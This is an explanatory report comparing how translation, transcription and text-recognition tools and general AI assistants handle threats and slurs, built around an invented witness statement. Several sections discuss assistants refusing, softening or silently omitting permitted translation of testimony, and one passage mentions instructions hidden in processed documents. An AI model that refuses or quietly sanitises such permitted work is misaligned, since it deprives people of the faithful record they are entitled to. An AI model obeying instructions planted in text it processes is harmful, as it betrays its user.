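# Who judges harmful content: translation, transcription and text-recognition tools compared with general AI assistants

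## What separates a single-purpose tool from a general assistant, and where can judgment sit?

For decades, translation software has turned text from one language into another, and transcription software has turned speech into writing. Text-recognition software, often called OCR (optical character recognition), has turned pictures of pages into searchable, editable text. In the 2020s people began to give the same jobs to general AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, which can translate a letter and then draft the reply.

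People sometimes give these products violent, hateful or dangerous text. A translation program usually translates it like any other text, while an assistant may decline to translate it, tone it down or add a warning. The difference matters to police, courts, journalists, content moderators and anyone who has received an abusive message in a language they cannot read.

In an invented case, a woman in Porto gives the police a statement about her neighbour. She tells them that he stood at her door and shouted "I will kill you", and she repeats the racial slur he added. The police make an audio recording of the interview and type it up as a page of Portuguese. Her lawyer in Leeds doesn't read Portuguese and needs the statement in English.

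The page contains a death threat and a slur, but the woman isn't threatening or insulting anyone. Philosophers call this the difference between using words and mentioning them. In *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech* (2024), Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues give legal disclosures and personal testimony as settings where people have to mention harmful language without using it.

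### Content, substance and instructions

A single-purpose tool does one fixed job on content the user supplies. A general assistant takes open-ended instructions and can write new content as well as process the user's own.

With a single-purpose tool, people decide what the output will say before the software runs. If a woman repeats what her neighbour said and a lawyer has it translated, the program contributes only the English. Someone who asks an assistant to write a threatening letter decides much less, perhaps a target and a tone, and the model writes the sentences.

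Single-purpose tools transform content, while general assistants can also generate it. Transformation changes the form of what the user supplied without adding new substance, whereas generation adds substance. Translation and transcription are clear examples of transformation, and summarising also counts, although it leaves things out. Rewriting is a borderline case. *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (Maskey, Dras and Naseem, 2026) treats translation as a legitimate task even when the text is alarming, but excludes rephrasing from its list of harmless tasks, because a request to rewrite a call for violence "persuasively" can itself be a harmful instruction. That seems right, since persuasive force that the source lacked is new substance.

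OpenAI's rules for its assistant make a similar distinction. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, a commentary on the February 2025 version, summarises them as allowing the assistant to transform "restricted" material, which includes hazardous information and sensitive personal data. Sexual content involving minors is prohibited even in transformations.

An assistant also takes instructions, and it may mistakenly take them from the text it is translating. If the typed statement happened to include the line "leave out the next paragraph", a classic translator would simply put that line into English, while an assistant might leave out the paragraph. Microsoft's documentation for its content filter lists a deliberate version of this as a type of attack, in which a third party puts malicious instructions inside a document that the AI system later processes. The lawyer also benefits from this flexibility,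 because she can ask an assistant for a literal version with the slur spelled out, whereas a classic translator has no place to type such a request.

Official definitions also depend on the range of tasks. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) defines "narrow AI" as AI specialised for one task or a few very similar ones. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), which interpret the EU's AI Act, start from two signs that a model is general-purpose: its training took more than 10²³ floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic), and it can generate language or turn text into images or video. A large transcription model could show both signs, because a transcript is text, but the Commission concludes that a model trained with 10²⁴ operations is not general-purpose if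 transcribing speech is all it can competently do. Size alone therefore does not show whether a model is general-purpose, and neither does the product's appearance, since a company can build a translation app on top of a general model.

### How the systems work

Early translation programs relied on hand-written dictionaries and grammar rules. From about 1990, researchers turned to statistical programs, which counted how often phrases in one language lined up with phrases in another across large collections of human translations. These programs then picked the wording with the best combined score for matching the source and reading like natural English. Neural translation, which took over in the mid-2010s, replaced the counts with a network that learned from the same sort of sentence pairs. All of these designs output only a candidate translation. The training pairs contain almost no refusals,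 because human translators rarely respond to a sentence by declining to translate it.

Older speech recognisers used separate components. One cut the recording into slices of a few hundredths of a second and estimated which speech sound each slice contained. A pronunciation dictionary joined the sounds into words, and a statistical model of which words tend to follow which chose between sequences that sounded alike. Many newer recognisers do all of this in a single neural network. Neither design needs a rule about offensive speech, but the training data can still affect how such speech is transcribed. If a slur is rare in the data, the recogniser may rate it as improbable and write a similar-sounding harmless word instead, making the transcript wrong even though nobody decided to clean it up.

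Text-recognition software starts with an image of a page, straightens it and finds the lines of print. Older systems then split each line into single characters and compared their shapes with stored patterns. Newer ones read a whole line at once with a neural network. A dictionary check often follows, to correct likely misreadings such as "rn" for "m". These steps process the threat on the typed page in the same way as any other text.

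The large language model at the core of an assistant learns from much broader material. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes how developers usually train one. In pre-training, they expose the model to billions or trillions of examples to produce a "base model" with wide general knowledge. In post-training, they refine it, partly by further training on chosen examples and partly by reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones. Most leading models use the transformer, a design that also brought large improvements in translation and speech recognition, so an assistant differs from those tools in what its developers trained it to do rather than in its type of network. For most assistants, that training includes refusing some requests.

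Developers can teach a model to refuse, or decline to do what the user asked, by training it on harmful requests paired with answers that decline. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) gives fairly mechanical drafting rules for one such collection. Every answer to an unsafe request must open with a clear refusal, followed by at least two sentences of explanation. Models can learn to repeat a formula almost word for word. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) examined 144 refusals in which OpenAI's GPT-4o gave no reason, and 72% of them were identical. Newer models vary their wording more and tend to give reasons.

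OpenAI has since moved away from a simple choice between complying and refusing. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, explain that the older training taught models to react to the intent a prompt suggested. Its results were brittle: the company's o3 model answered a neutrally worded technical question and refused a more sinister-sounding request for the same information. The newer method, which OpenAI introduced with GPT-5, judges the answer. Each answer receives a safety score *s* and a helpfulness score *h*, both between 0 and 1, and the reward in training is their product:

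*r* = *h* × *s*

An answer that clearly breaks the policy has *s* = 0 and earns nothing, however helpful it is.

The score for translating the witness statement depends heavily on *s*, because any faithful translation has to contain the threat and the slur. If quotation counts as harmless, the faithful version scores close to 1. If the slur lowers *s* to 0.5, the faithful version scores at most 0.5, while a softened version with *h* = 0.7 and *s* = 1 scores 0.7, so training pushes the model towards softening. These figures are invented, and the policy that Yuan and colleagues describe for illicit conduct is based on whether an answer would materially lower the barrier to harm, which a translated quotation hardly does. Still, the arithmetic shows how a model could learn to soften testimony without any developer wanting that result.

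Researchers call it over-refusal when a model declines a request it should have fulfilled. This report defines it as refusing a request that the company's stated policy allows. Maskey and colleagues define it as refusing a safe request that merely resembles a harmful one, and their examples include a request to translate into French a question about making chlorine gas at home. The two definitions usually agree, but they differ when a policy forbids something harmless. A model that follows such a policy is doing what its developers intended, so the people who wrote the policy are responsible for the refusal.

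### The model, the product and the user

The product the lawyer opens in her browser is more than a model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* distinguishes GPT-5, a model, from ChatGPT, a system that combines several models with a chat interface, web access and other components. Such a system may also include a filter that blocks harmful inputs or outputs. Judgment about harmful content can therefore sit at three layers.

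The model layer is judgment trained into the model, which appears when the model refuses, softens or comments on content. The product layer is everything a company puts around the model, including word filters, classifiers, default settings, monitoring and account enforcement. The user layer is judgment left to the person using the product, through settings and terms of use. Different information is available at each layer.

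| Layer | Who sets it | Information available | Usually missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | The company that trains the model | The text of the request and the conversation around it | Who is asking, why, and what happens to the output |
| Product | The company that runs the product | The text, plus the account, its settings and its pattern of use | The purpose, except where the pattern of use suggests it |
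| User | The person using the product | The purpose, the source of the text and its intended reader | Sometimes the content itself |

OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) acknowledges the gap in the top row. The assistant can rely only on what is observable in the current interaction, and it rarely has information about the user's full situation, intent or later use of the answer. Features such as memory and custom instructions can narrow the gap but do not close it. Suppose the lawyer copies only the Portuguese sentence for "I will kill you" from the statement to check the English, and the neighbour types the same sentence so he can text the translation to an English-speaking tenant. The two requests are identical, so a more capable model would be no better at telling them apart.

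The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor based a general argument on this kind of case in *AI safety is not a model property* (2024), an essay in their newsletter AI Snake Oil. Their main example is the phishing email, which tricks its reader into opening a malicious link. The email's text can be ordinary because the malicious content is on the linked page, which the model writing the email never receives. A model could avoid writing phishing emails only by refusing to write emails. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that defences against misuse should sit mainly outside the model. They consider monitoring one of the easier defences because an investigator can review hundreds of queries from an account, while a model has to react to each query as it arrives. Forty threats translated for the same recipient on the neighbour's account would be much stronger evidence of misuse than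 any one of them.

Narayanan and Kapoor allow exceptions for some material, such as AI-made child sexual abuse imagery, that is wrong whatever anyone does with it, so the missing context makes no difference. *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, a reply on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects to their headline more than to their examples. It argues that some safeguards belong in the model and others in the system or the place of use, and that blanket rules in either direction do not help. Both positions leave room for some judgment in the model. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument applies strongly to translation, because a request to translate typically includes the text but not the reason for translating it.

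Part of judging harm is easier for a single-purpose tool because its job is fixed. *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) contrasts traditional safety engineering, which assesses a system in its context of use, with work on frontier models, which typically covers dangers beyond any specific application. A company that sells transcription to courts can examine what goes wrong in courts, while a company that trains a general model has to choose behaviour for many kinds of users at once, including courts, schools and stalkers.

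The user layer has the best information about purpose, but users can lie about it. They also may not know what the material contains. The lawyer cannot read the Portuguese page until someone translates it, so she cannot judge its contents beforehand or warn the software about them.

### One statement, four systems

When the lawyer pastes the Portuguese into a classic translator, she gets an English version that, barring translation errors, keeps both the threat and the slur. The neighbour and the witness decided what the text says. The company had already chosen to build a product that translates text without filtering it.

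A word filter is a list of terms that a product masks, removes or marks wherever they occur. Suppose a transcription tool with such a filter processes a Portuguese recording of a threat that includes a slur. The transcript shows the slur as a row of asterisks, but the rest of the threat remains because the list contains only single words and each of the remaining words is ordinary. Whoever compiled the list and whoever left the filter on together decided what the reader sees. Because the asterisks are visible, a lawyer who wants to know whether the threat was racially motivated can tell that a word is missing and go back to the audio.

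An assistant that may refuse could produce several results from the typed page. It might translate everything. It might decline, in which case the lawyer would know she has no translation and could try another product. Or it might report that the neighbour "threatened her and used offensive language", which reads smoothly but omits the evidence. This last result is the most worrying, because a reader without Portuguese has no sign that anything has changed. In all three cases, the developers' training choices determined what the lawyer sees, before any of them had read the statement.

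*Correction: the garbled sentence in the paragraph above, beginning "This last result", should read: "The softened version is the hardest to catch, because a reader without Portuguese has no sign that anything has changed."*

The fourth system puts an assistant behind a content classifier, a separate model that scores text for categories of harm and blocks anything above a set threshold. The assistant may translate the page perfectly, but the lawyer may still receive only an error message because the translation scored too high. In that case, the people who trained the classifier and the people who set the threshold decided what she sees, and they overrode the assistant's translation.

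Suppose the classifier scores violence from 0 to 1 and the product blocks text above a threshold of 0.7. The witness statement is harmless but scores 0.82, so the product blocks it, which is a false positive. The product can also let harmful text through, which is a false negative. A real message from the neighbour, "I know when your daughter leaves school", passes with a score of 0.15 because it contains no violent word.

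Raising the threshold to 0.85 would let the statement through, but it would also let through a second real threat from the neighbour, which is blunter, contains no slur and scores 0.78. Lowering the threshold to catch the message about the daughter would block much ordinary writing. No threshold gets every text right with these scores, so whoever sets it chooses which kind of mistake will be more common.

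In 2024, Gligorić and colleagues found the same trade-off between models when they asked them to tell hateful statements from replies that mentioned hateful language in order to rebut it. GPT-4 mistook 20% of the rebuttals for hateful statements and missed about 4% of the hateful statements. The older GPT-3.5 Turbo mistook about 7% of the rebuttals but missed 20% of the hateful statements. Newer models have replaced both, so these rates are out of date, but a product team still has to decide which error it would rather make.

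## What do single-purpose tools do with offensive or dangerous content?

Most single-purpose tools process whatever they receive. When they do interfere, they usually use a word filter, which doesn't catch a politely worded threat or instructions for making explosives.

The products differ mainly in what the filter does to a word, whether it is on by default, and who can change it. In the table, "developer" means the company that builds an app or website on the service, so the person who reads the result may have no say in how the filter is set.

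| Job | Product | What the filter can do | Default | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | Azure Translator (Microsoft) | Mask, tag or delete | Leaves the word | Developer |
| Translation | Amazon Translate | Mask | No mask, but the model prefers clean words | Developer, for the mask |
| Translation | Google Cloud Translation | No word filter | Leaves the word | Not applicable |
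| Speech translation | DeepL Voice | Mask | Masks | Nobody outside DeepL |
| Transcription | Azure Speech (Microsoft) | Mask or remove | Masks | Developer |
| Transcription | Google Cloud Speech-to-Text | Mask all but the first letter | Leaves the word | Developer |
| Transcription | Amazon Transcribe | Mask, remove or tag words on the customer's own list | Leaves the word | Developer |
| Captions | YouTube automatic captions | Mask | Masks | Channel owner |
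| Captions | Microsoft Teams live captions | Mask | Masks, changing in 2026 to leaving the word | Each user |
| Text recognition | Tesseract | No word filter | Leaves the word | Not applicable |
| Text recognition | Google, Amazon and Microsoft cloud services | No word filter | Leaves the word | Not applicable |

### Translation services

Azure Translator keeps swear words in its translations unless a developer chooses another setting. In an example from Microsoft's *Profanity filtering*, a Spanish complaint about a car becomes "What a [swear word] car" by default. A developer can instead have the service replace the swear word with asterisks, put tags around it, or delete it. Deleting it leaves "What a car", which sounds like praise.

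If the lawyer in Leeds used an app with deletion switched on, the app would remove the slur from her client's statement without any sign that a word was missing. Tags would be more useful to her than asterisks, because an app can use them to warn her about the word and still show it.

Even without a filter, translation can change the strength of a swear word. Microsoft notes that cultures differ in which words they consider profane and how profane they consider them, so a translation may be stronger or milder than the original. Human translators have this problem too, because it comes partly from language itself.

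Amazon Translate avoids profanity by default. *Amazon Translate announces profanity masking* (2021) explains that the service already "chooses clean words", and that AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, was adding an optional mask in December 2021. The default affects the wording of the translation itself, so it works like softening at the model layer, though most people would think of the product as a plain tool. A reader who sees "idiot" cannot tell whether the original word was much worse.

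The optional mask replaces each profane word with the same five characters, "?$#@$". AWS suggests using it for video captions and for chat inside games, where a company may want text suitable for children. The mask does not work in every language. According to AWS's *TranslationSettings*, if a developer submits a job in several languages and one doesn't support masking, the service masks nothing in any of them.

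Google's translation service for developers has no comparable setting. DeepL Voice, a live-speech product from the German translation company DeepL, masks profanity with asterisks in transcripts and translated captions but leaves the spoken audio unchanged. DeepL states that neither users nor team administrators can turn this off. The asterisks sometimes cover neighbouring words too, particularly in Japanese, Chinese and Thai, because those languages do not put spaces between words and the software cannot always find where the offensive word ends.

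### Speech and text recognition

Microsoft, Google and Amazon all sell speech recognition to developers, each with a different default for swear words. Microsoft's Azure Speech masks them with asterisks by default. VasaviLankipalle-MSFT (2023), a moderator on Microsoft's help forum, listed the other options as removing them or leaving them raw. Google's service leaves swear words in unless a developer turns on a filter, which replaces all but the first letter with asterisks.

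Amazon Transcribe leaves it to customers to decide what counts as offensive, by having them write the list of words to filter. AWS's *Using custom vocabulary filters to delete, mask, or flag words* describes three ways to treat a listed word: replace it with three asterisks, delete it, or tag it and leave it readable. The list can contain anything. AWS gives the example of a company that hides the name of an unreleased product in its meeting transcripts. Without a list, the service hides nothing.

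YouTube's automatic captions replace what the company calls potentially inappropriate words with two underscores in square brackets. According to YouTube's *Use automatic captioning*, the channel owner can turn this off, and it never affects the audio or any manually edited captions. Viewers cannot change the setting. In Microsoft Teams meetings, each person controls the captions on their own screen.

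Text-recognition tools interfere with content less than translation or transcription tools do. Tesseract, a free program that people run on their own computers, returns the characters it finds and has no list of forbidden words. The cloud services from Google, Amazon and Microsoft also return the words as read. All three companies sell checks for violent or sexual images, but developers have to request these separately.

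Text recognition may go unfiltered because few people read its output casually. People use it to make archives searchable or to copy figures from invoices into accounts, where a missing word is just an error. Captions are shown to colleagues or children, so companies worry more about their content.

### Rules in the terms and filters in the software

A company can forbid a use without building anything to prevent it. AWS's acceptable use policy bars customers from using its services, including Amazon Translate, to threaten people or incite violence. The clean-word preference and the optional mask have little to do with that rule. If the witness's neighbour translated politely phrased threats through an app built on the service, he would break the terms without triggering a filter. The lawyer may get symbols in place of a quoted slur, even though translating it breaks no rule.

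A tool's terms of use can prohibit specific purposes, because users can read the terms and know what they intend to do. A word filter can check only the words themselves. To enforce the terms, the company has to learn about the misuse, perhaps from a victim's complaint, and then act against an account.

Microsoft also leaves part of the filtering to its customers. Its *Azure Translator security guidelines* advise anyone who runs a public translation service to "apply content filtering as necessary". This makes sense to the extent that customers know whether their service is for court interpreters or schoolchildren, but they have to work out what filtering is necessary.

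### The dispute over masked captions

Many people who watch captioned video can also hear the audio, so they can easily tell what a word filter has changed. *Producing Captions*, guidance from the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets standards for the web, tells caption writers not to censor and to include objectionable words if they are in the audio.

Large platforms have often censored automatic captions. In September 2020 YouTube began masking words in its captions but not in the soundtrack, so deaf viewers missed words that hearing viewers could still hear. *Frustration as Instagram Stories automatic captions feature censors swear words* (2021), published by the British deaf news site The Limping Chicken, quotes the YouTuber Rikki Poynter, who called the practice infantilising, particularly for adults.

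Instagram went further in May 2021. When users added automatic captions to a Story, a short-lived post, the software replaced swear words with symbols and beeped them out of the audio. The complaint shifted because hearing viewers now lost the words too, which gave creators who wanted to keep their Stories intact a reason to leave captions off. Charlotte Hyde, a deaf accessibility advocate, wrote, "You can only swear if you don't make your story accessible."

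Masking also removes meaning. Bailey, who writes about web accessibility, gives two common vulgar phrases, one meaning that a situation is disturbing and the other that somebody has botched something. Masking turns both into "This is ****** up". Deaf colleagues reading the masked text have to guess whether to be alarmed or annoyed, because they can't hear which phrase was used.

Bailey also read the same seven swear words to several products with captions switched on. Zoom, Slack, TikTok and Figma showed all seven. Google Meet hid five, Instagram four and Skype all seven, although Skype often briefly showed a word before covering it. The test was informal, with one speaker and one sentence, and Bailey ran it in 2023 or earlier, so individual results may have changed. It does show that companies selling similar services to similar offices had made opposite choices.

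In Bailey's test, the dictation program Dragon Home wrote similar-sounding innocent words, such as "flock" and "shipped", instead of masking swear words with asterisks. A filter could cause this, but so could a recogniser that assigns swear words a low probability, and the test cannot show which was responsible. Either way, the program changes the words of people who dictate because they cannot use a keyboard, and readers see no asterisks to indicate the change.

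In its defence, Facebook, which owned Instagram, told The Limping Chicken that offensive language can hurt people and that nobody should have that experience on the platform. It added that creators could restore a word by editing the caption. Preventing hurt would be a reason to restrict swearing across Instagram, but it is a weak reason to restrict it only in posts with captions.

YouTube's defence is better. It presents the mask as protection against speech recognition inserting an offensive word by mistake. Such a mistake can do real damage, since a caption that wrongly attributes a slur to a teacher is worse than one that misspells a town. But the mask only partly fixes this. DeepL warns that its software sometimes mistakes names and technical terms for profanity, and that asterisks do not necessarily mean anybody said anything inappropriate. Most readers will not know that, and if they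 see asterisks where a colleague's surname should be, they will probably assume the speaker swore.

A filter aimed at misheard words would use the recogniser's confidence score for each word. A list of swear words hides clearly spoken ones too, which suggests that the companies also care about how the captions look.

Much then depends on the default. In *Why you should never censor audible profanity in captions/subtitles*, Khalifa accepts that YouTube's setting can be changed but asks who would bother. The channel owner has to change it, and usually doesn't need the captions because they can hear the video.

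Microsoft has now accepted much of the objection. In 2023 it let Teams users turn off the filter and see "every word as they were spoken" (Microsoft, *Profanity filtering control for live captions in Teams meetings*), but they had to know the setting existed. In May 2026 it announced that the filter would be off by default for anyone who had never set it, so that captions would reflect speech more accurately, support accessibility and fit regional rules, including those of the EU (Microsoft, 2026). The change was due worldwide in mid-June, though Microsoft revised the timetable in August. People who dislike swearing can still turn the filter on for their own screen without changing what others see.

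### Offensive words that translation adds

So far the question has been what tools remove. They can also put offensive words into a text that had none.

In *Toxicity in Multilingual Machine Translation at Scale*, Costa-jussà, Smith and colleagues (2023) at Meta measured the toxicity that the company's own translation model, NLLB, added to harmless and hostile sentences alike. They built 472,991 English sentences from templates, such as "I am a disabled parent" or "I hate" followed by a group of people. The sentences used nearly 600 descriptions of people, covering age, religion, disability and other traits. The model translated all of them into 164 languages. The researchers then searched each translation for words on a list for that language, which covered swear words, common insults, hate speech and sexual terms. The same kind of search found nothing in the English originals, so they treated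 any match as toxicity the model had added.

The rate ranged from 0% to 5% across languages and was under 1% in all but 13. The researchers discarded languages above 5% because those word lists turned out to be faulty, so the top of the range partly reflects that cutoff.

Two examples show how the model can introduce offensive language. When translating "I'm a gangly child" into Catalan, it mistranslated "gangly" as a strong insult. When translating "I love being chubby" into French, it added a vulgar word that corresponded to nothing in the English.

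To separate these causes, the researchers estimated how much each output word depended on the source sentence and how much on the words the model had already written. When the source contributed less than 40%, they considered the word a likely invention. By that test, 45.6% of the toxic words had a solid connection to the source, so they were probably mistranslations. The figure for harmless words was not much higher, at 54.8%. The measure helps explain the errors but would be a poor way to detect them. The best warning sign the team found, a low source contribution combined with unstable wording, flagged 11% of all translations but caught only 22% of the toxic ones.

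Word lists are sometimes wrong, so native speakers checked the matches in eight translation directions. All 1,827 Spanish matches were offensive, as were all but one of the 898 French matches. In Simplified Chinese, 29 of the 49 matches were false alarms, as were about a third of those in Western Persian. After those corrections, roughly 1% of the Basque and Kinyarwanda translations contained an added offensive word, compared with about 0.2% of the French and 0.03% of the Catalan.

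These rates come from sentences that researchers chose because they were likely to cause trouble. On a standard set of formal sentences, the same checkers confirmed four cases in Kinyarwanda, one in Simplified Chinese and none in the other languages, so a business letter is unlikely to be affected. Apart from nonsense words, translations added toxicity most often to descriptions of sexual orientation (1.5% of translations), followed by gender and sex (0.7%) and disability (0.4%).

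The model dates from 2022, and the study did not test commercial services. In spring 2025, Taiwanese news outlets reported that certain French and Chinese inputs made one such service, Google Translate, produce lines about people in China being killed. The OECD's *Google Translate Malfunctions Yield Inflammatory Translations*, an entry in a database of AI incidents, classes the case as a malfunction and lists a report that the fault had been fixed. The entry's summary is machine-written, and a handful of inputs cannot show how often such errors occur.

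A word filter on the output would hide many of these added insults, but the reader would see asterisks and conclude that the author had sworn. To tell an added insult from one that was in the original, the software has to compare the translation with the source.

### Violent sentences that nobody spoke

Transcription can add whole sentences. The best-documented case is Whisper, a speech recogniser that OpenAI released in September 2022.

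In *Careless Whisper*, Koenecke, Choi and colleagues (2024) tested Whisper in April and May 2023 on nearly 40 hours of English interviews. Some speakers had aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke, and the rest were a control group. The researchers cut the recordings into 13,140 pieces of about a sentence each and ran each piece through Whisper twice. They had noticed that invented passages usually changed between runs while the genuine words stayed much the same, so they picked out pieces whose two transcripts differed by several words and ran longer than the human transcript. They then checked these by hand.

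Whisper invented text in 187 pieces, or 1.4%. The true rate was probably higher, because the method missed any invented text that came out the same both times.

Across both runs, 312 transcripts contained invented text, and 38% of those were harmful by the researchers' categories. Of the 312, 19% involved violence, sexual innuendo or stereotypes, 13% made up names, relationships or illnesses, and 8% implied a false authority, for instance by sending the reader to a website. When one speaker said only that a boy was going to take an umbrella, Whisper added that somebody "killed a number of people". When another mentioned calling the fire department, it added a "blood-soaked stroller".

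Here, a tool built only to transform content is generating new content. A word filter would have little effect, because "killed" is an ordinary word that belongs in any accurate transcript of a murder trial.

Whisper invents text because it writes a transcript one piece at a time, using both the sound and the words it has already written. When the sound carries little information, as during a pause, it relies mainly on patterns it learned from text and continues fluently. In the recordings of people with aphasia, 41% of the time contained no detectable voice and the rate of inventions was 1.7%, compared with 15% and 1.2% in the control group. A frightened witness who keeps stopping to collect herself might leave similar gaps for Whisper to fill.

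When the researchers ran the 187 pieces again in December 2023, after OpenAI had updated Whisper, only 12 still made Whisper invent text. They also ran the pieces through services from Google, Amazon, Microsoft, AssemblyAI and Rev AI, found no comparable inventions, and concluded that the problem was specific to OpenAI at the time. However, the comparison favoured the rivals, because the pieces had been chosen for Whisper's failures. A fair test would also have included the pieces on which each rival was most likely to fail.

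Later work found the same fault in other speech models. *Whisper-Aware LLM* (2026), which is about whispered speech rather than the Whisper model, tested several of them on recordings that contained only noise. Four of them, including the recent Qwen3-ASR and Seed-ASR, produced text for 25% to 36% of the files.

Whisper's large-v3 version is downloaded about 4.6 million times a month and still transcribes real speech very well, according to *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (Zolkepli, 2026). Zolkepli also tested it on recordings with no speech, for which the correct transcript is blank. It wrote words for 61.9% of 42 clips of quiet rooms, 97.0% of 600 clips of music and 89.9% of 1,168 clips of other sounds.

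Those figures are far higher than Koenecke's 1.4%, but the two studies measured different things. Koenecke and colleagues measured how often Whisper adds something to a person's sentence, while Zolkepli measured how often it outputs no text when nobody is speaking. Zolkepli also ran the model on its own with its simplest settings. Many products first run a detector that cuts out stretches without a voice, so their users see far less invented text.

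How often Whisper invents text also depends heavily on the recordings. Aparin, Popov and colleagues got invented text from the same version on 86.88% of their recordings without speech, as they report in *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders* (2026). An earlier experiment, *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio* (2025), got it on 40.3%, according to *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026). Zolkepli searched existing collections and found the fault in 54.70% of clips from a collection of noisy YouTube audio, but in 0.41% of clips from one whose editors had already trimmed them to speech. A company that tests its product only on clean recordings is therefore likely to miss the problem.

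The 2025 experiment found that Whisper mostly invents stock phrases over silence, such as the thanks and sign-offs that end online videos. Its researchers listed the most common ones so that software could delete them. Like other word filters, this can also remove real speech, since people sometimes do say "thank you for watching". Violent inventions are rarer and more varied, so a list is less likely to contain them.

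Retraining works better, but it can teach a model to write less even when someone is talking. A Malay version of Whisper, trained partly on recordings without speech, wrote words for only 9.3% of the clips of other sounds. But it also recovered just 41.1% of short phrases that people had really spoken, against 69.8% for large-v3. Zolkepli avoided this by training on both silence with a blank transcript and recordings of people saying the same stock phrases. The best resulting model wrote words for 2.4% of the quiet-room clips and recovered 82.7% of the spoken phrases. On a harder set of real recordings without voices, it still invented words 47.8% of the time, down from 99.9%.

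Aparin and colleagues adjusted the signals inside the model while it ran, without retraining it. This reduced their figure from 86.88% to 27.33%, with a small loss of accuracy on speech. *CrisperWhisper* (2024), a modified version of Whisper that records exactly when each word begins and ends, produced no harmful inventions on the recordings where Whisper had invented text in Koenecke's study. It got stuck repeating itself on ten of them, and its developers removed the repeats by deleting any word fragment shorter than a twentieth of a second.

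All this suggests that a tool with no opinions about content is not necessarily neutral. Nobody at OpenAI chose to add a killing to the transcript of a story about an umbrella, but neither the speaker nor the person who uploaded the recording supplied it. The responsibility can therefore only lie with those who trained the model or put it into a product without checking its output.

### The tool that refuses banknotes

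Banknotes are one kind of content that ordinary copying tools have blocked for decades. Many colour photocopiers will not copy them, and the image editor Photoshop will not open good scans of many notes.

In 2002 the computer scientist Markus Kuhn worked out that one copier would not copy a page if it found a pattern of five small rings with the right spacing. Euro notes and many other currencies repeat this pattern across their designs, often disguised as decoration. Photoshop has had a banknote detector since 2003, but it appears to rely on a different mark, which the detector's makers keep secret. An association of central banks supplied the software, and Adobe built it into Photoshop without learning how it works internally. Users cannot switch it off.

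The central banks made the judgment here when they decided what to forbid. They also made the detector and printed the marks on the notes. The tool only has to detect those marks, regardless of who is copying the note or why.

Even so, the detector stops some lawful work. US law, for example, allows one-sided colour pictures of banknotes if they are much smaller or much larger than the original. A museum designer who scans a note for a two-metre poster is within the law, but the detector reacts when the designer opens the scan, before anyone prints it. Central banks can accept that mistake because few people need such a scan and the banks can supply approved pictures to those who do.

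Threats come without printed marks, so a translator built to turn them away like banknotes would turn away the witness's statement too.

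## What do the published rules for assistants say about translating harmful text?

A translation program needs few rules about content because, apart from mistakes, it gives people only what was already in their text. An assistant can add information they didn't have. For example, someone who asks how to make methamphetamine may know only the drug's name, and a capable model could supply the quantities, temperatures and timings.

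The Model Spec is OpenAI's published description of how it wants its models to behave. In the version of 27 October 2025, OpenAI (2025) lets the assistant explain what methamphetamine is and why it is dangerous, but forbids it to give a precise recipe.

OpenAI treats disguised harmful content the same as undisguised content, and its examples of disguise include writing backwards, in cipher or in another language. Without that rule, a user could get harmful instructions by asking for them in Latin. But the rule alone would also stop the assistant from translating harmful instructions that police had found in a suspect's kitchen. OpenAI therefore makes an exception for material that users supply, and the scope of this exception depends on the category of material.

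### Three categories of content

| Category | Examples | May the assistant write it? | May it transform the user's copy? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Sexual content involving minors | No | No |
| Restricted | Instructions for making weapons, private phone numbers | No, whatever the purpose | Yes, within limits |
| Sensitive | Erotica, extreme gore | Only in suitable contexts, such as medicine, history or news | Yes, within limits |

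Sexual content involving minors is OpenAI's only prohibited category. The ban covers fiction as well as fact and applies even when the user supplies the text, with no exception for courts or police. The assistant may still discuss the subject without graphic detail, such as when someone describes abuse they suffered. If the witness in Porto had mentioned in general terms that her neighbour abused a child, the assistant could translate that. If her statement went into graphic detail, as evidence sometimes does, the lawyer would need another tool or a human translator.

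The user's reasons make no difference for restricted content. The assistant should not give a poison recipe to a historian or a would-be poisoner, but it may translate a recipe that either of them already has. OpenAI's rules on copyrighted work appear under the same heading. The assistant may translate a song that the user pastes in, but it should not provide the lyrics if the user gives only the title.

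Context matters more for sensitive content. The assistant may describe a wound graphically for a news report, but it should not produce gore for its own sake.

OpenAI words the exception as a duty. It writes that the assistant "should comply" with these requests, and elsewhere that it should never refuse unless its instructions require it, so a needless refusal also violates the Spec.

Each rule in the Spec has a level that determines who can override it. The exception is at the highest level, "root", so neither users nor developers can change it. It is probably there because it has to modify other root rules, such as the one on dangerous instructions, rather than to restrict developers. Read literally, though, it would prevent a company building a homework app for children from telling the model to leave sexual passages untranslated, which would be odd because OpenAI promises developers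 broad latitude.

### Do hate speech and extremist text count?

OpenAI does not directly say whether the exception covers the slur in the witness's statement. The exception overrides only the rules on restricted and sensitive content. OpenAI's examples of sensitive content are erotica and gore, so hate speech might fall outside the exception.

The order of the document suggests otherwise. The rules on extremist and hateful content come after the heading "Sensitive content in appropriate contexts", directly below the rule on erotica and gore. This is weak evidence, because the exception also covers restricted content, yet it appears further down the same list.

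By elimination, hate speech must be sensitive content. It can't be prohibited content, because that category has only one member. It can't be restricted content either, because OpenAI allows no contextual exceptions for that category, yet it lets the assistant quote hateful and extremist material for criticism, analysis or education. OpenAI also lists content moderation as a legitimate use of the exception, and moderators deal with hate speech constantly. The exception therefore almost certainly covers hateful and extremist text, and the assistant should translate the statement with the slur included.

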